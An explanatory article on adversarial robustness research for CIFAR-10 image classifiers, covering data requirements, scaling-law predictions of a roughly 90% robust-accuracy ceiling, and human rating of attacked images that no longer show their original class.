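Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem in which robustness requires an enormous amount of data. Each input has one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label, and many strong coordinates, each +1 or −1, that determine the label through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate and always be right. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must rely on the rule, and it does no better than chance on combinations of strong coordinates missing from the training set. With 20 strong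 coordinates there are about a million combinations. A training set of 100,000 examples covers at most 9.5% of them, which limits average robust accuracy to 54.8%. Doubling the set raises the limit to 59.5%, and all of that gain comes from inputs whose combinations were missing from the smaller set. If real images behaved the same way, extra data would mainly help the hard ones.

CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

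| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variation | Clean test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

A classifier can reach 85% accuracy using only faint directions that a small perturbation can overwrite, while the directions with most of the variation are hard to learn from. In the version published in 2025, Prach and Lampert conclude that robust classification is strictly harder than ordinary classification and therefore needs more data. They measured only averages, so it remains untested whether the gains on real CIFAR-10 images go to the hard ones, as they do in the constructed problem.

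### A predicted ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale could go. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images from seven generators. They then fitted formulas for the test loss. With a perfect generator, whose FID would be zero, the formula is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

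where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse generators increase both E and B. The formula also predicted the loss for two generators that had played no part in the fit, although it fitted poorly once the worst generator was included.

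According to the formulas, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the generator is good. Earlier record holders were too large for their data. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million.

Even with unlimited computation and a perfect generator, the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. At that level the hard half would be at least 80% robust, and the gap could be no larger than 20 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model used a little over 10²¹. The prediction therefore extends the fitted curves to about a billion times more computation, and a small error in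 the fitted exponents could change it considerably. It also applies only to this type of network and training method, and a better method could reach the same robustness with much less computation.

### Attacked images that people can't recognise

To find out why the curve might stop at 90%, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best model. The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also recognised all 7,371 images the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

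Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images are invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

The count of 727 is rough and comes from only three raters, who worked on the project. They also made some mistakes on the unattacked versions, so a few of these images may have been unclear or wrongly labelled from the start. But nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, and some of those may also have an invalid version within the budget.

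This finding can be right even if Yang and colleagues are also right that, because images of different classes are far apart, a classifier could be both highly accurate and highly robust on these test sets. A classifier that labels each image by the nearest photograph would still call an attacked horse a horse, even if the picture now looked like a deer to every person. The benchmark would count that as correct, so its ceiling isn't a strict mathematical limit. But a model that classifies images as people do would be marked wrong on such images.

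### How much of the hard half is out of reach?

Suppose that all the best model's failures are in the hard half, which then divides as follows.

| Hard half of the CIFAR-10 test set | Images | Share of the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2,371 | 47.4% |
| Fooled the model, but people can recognise the attacked image | 1,902 | 38.0% |
| Invalid after the attack | 727 | 14.5% |

At 8/255, about 15% of the hard half is probably unrecoverable by any training method, or somewhat less if some invalid images belong to the easy half. Zhang and Sun's ceiling implied a much higher figure, 65%, but the best model now clearly exceeds that ceiling. Images that are still recognisable but misclassified outnumber the invalid ones by more than two to one, so most of the remaining robust error is due to the model.

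Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the test, which raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% without changing the model. These images are probably concentrated in the hard half, so measured accuracy would rise most there. A claimed gain on hard images therefore has to be measured on the same test images before and after.

Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. The network is then trained, for example, to label a picture "horse" when it looks like a deer. More data or a larger network doesn't remove that conflict, but limiting those images to smaller perturbations during training can.
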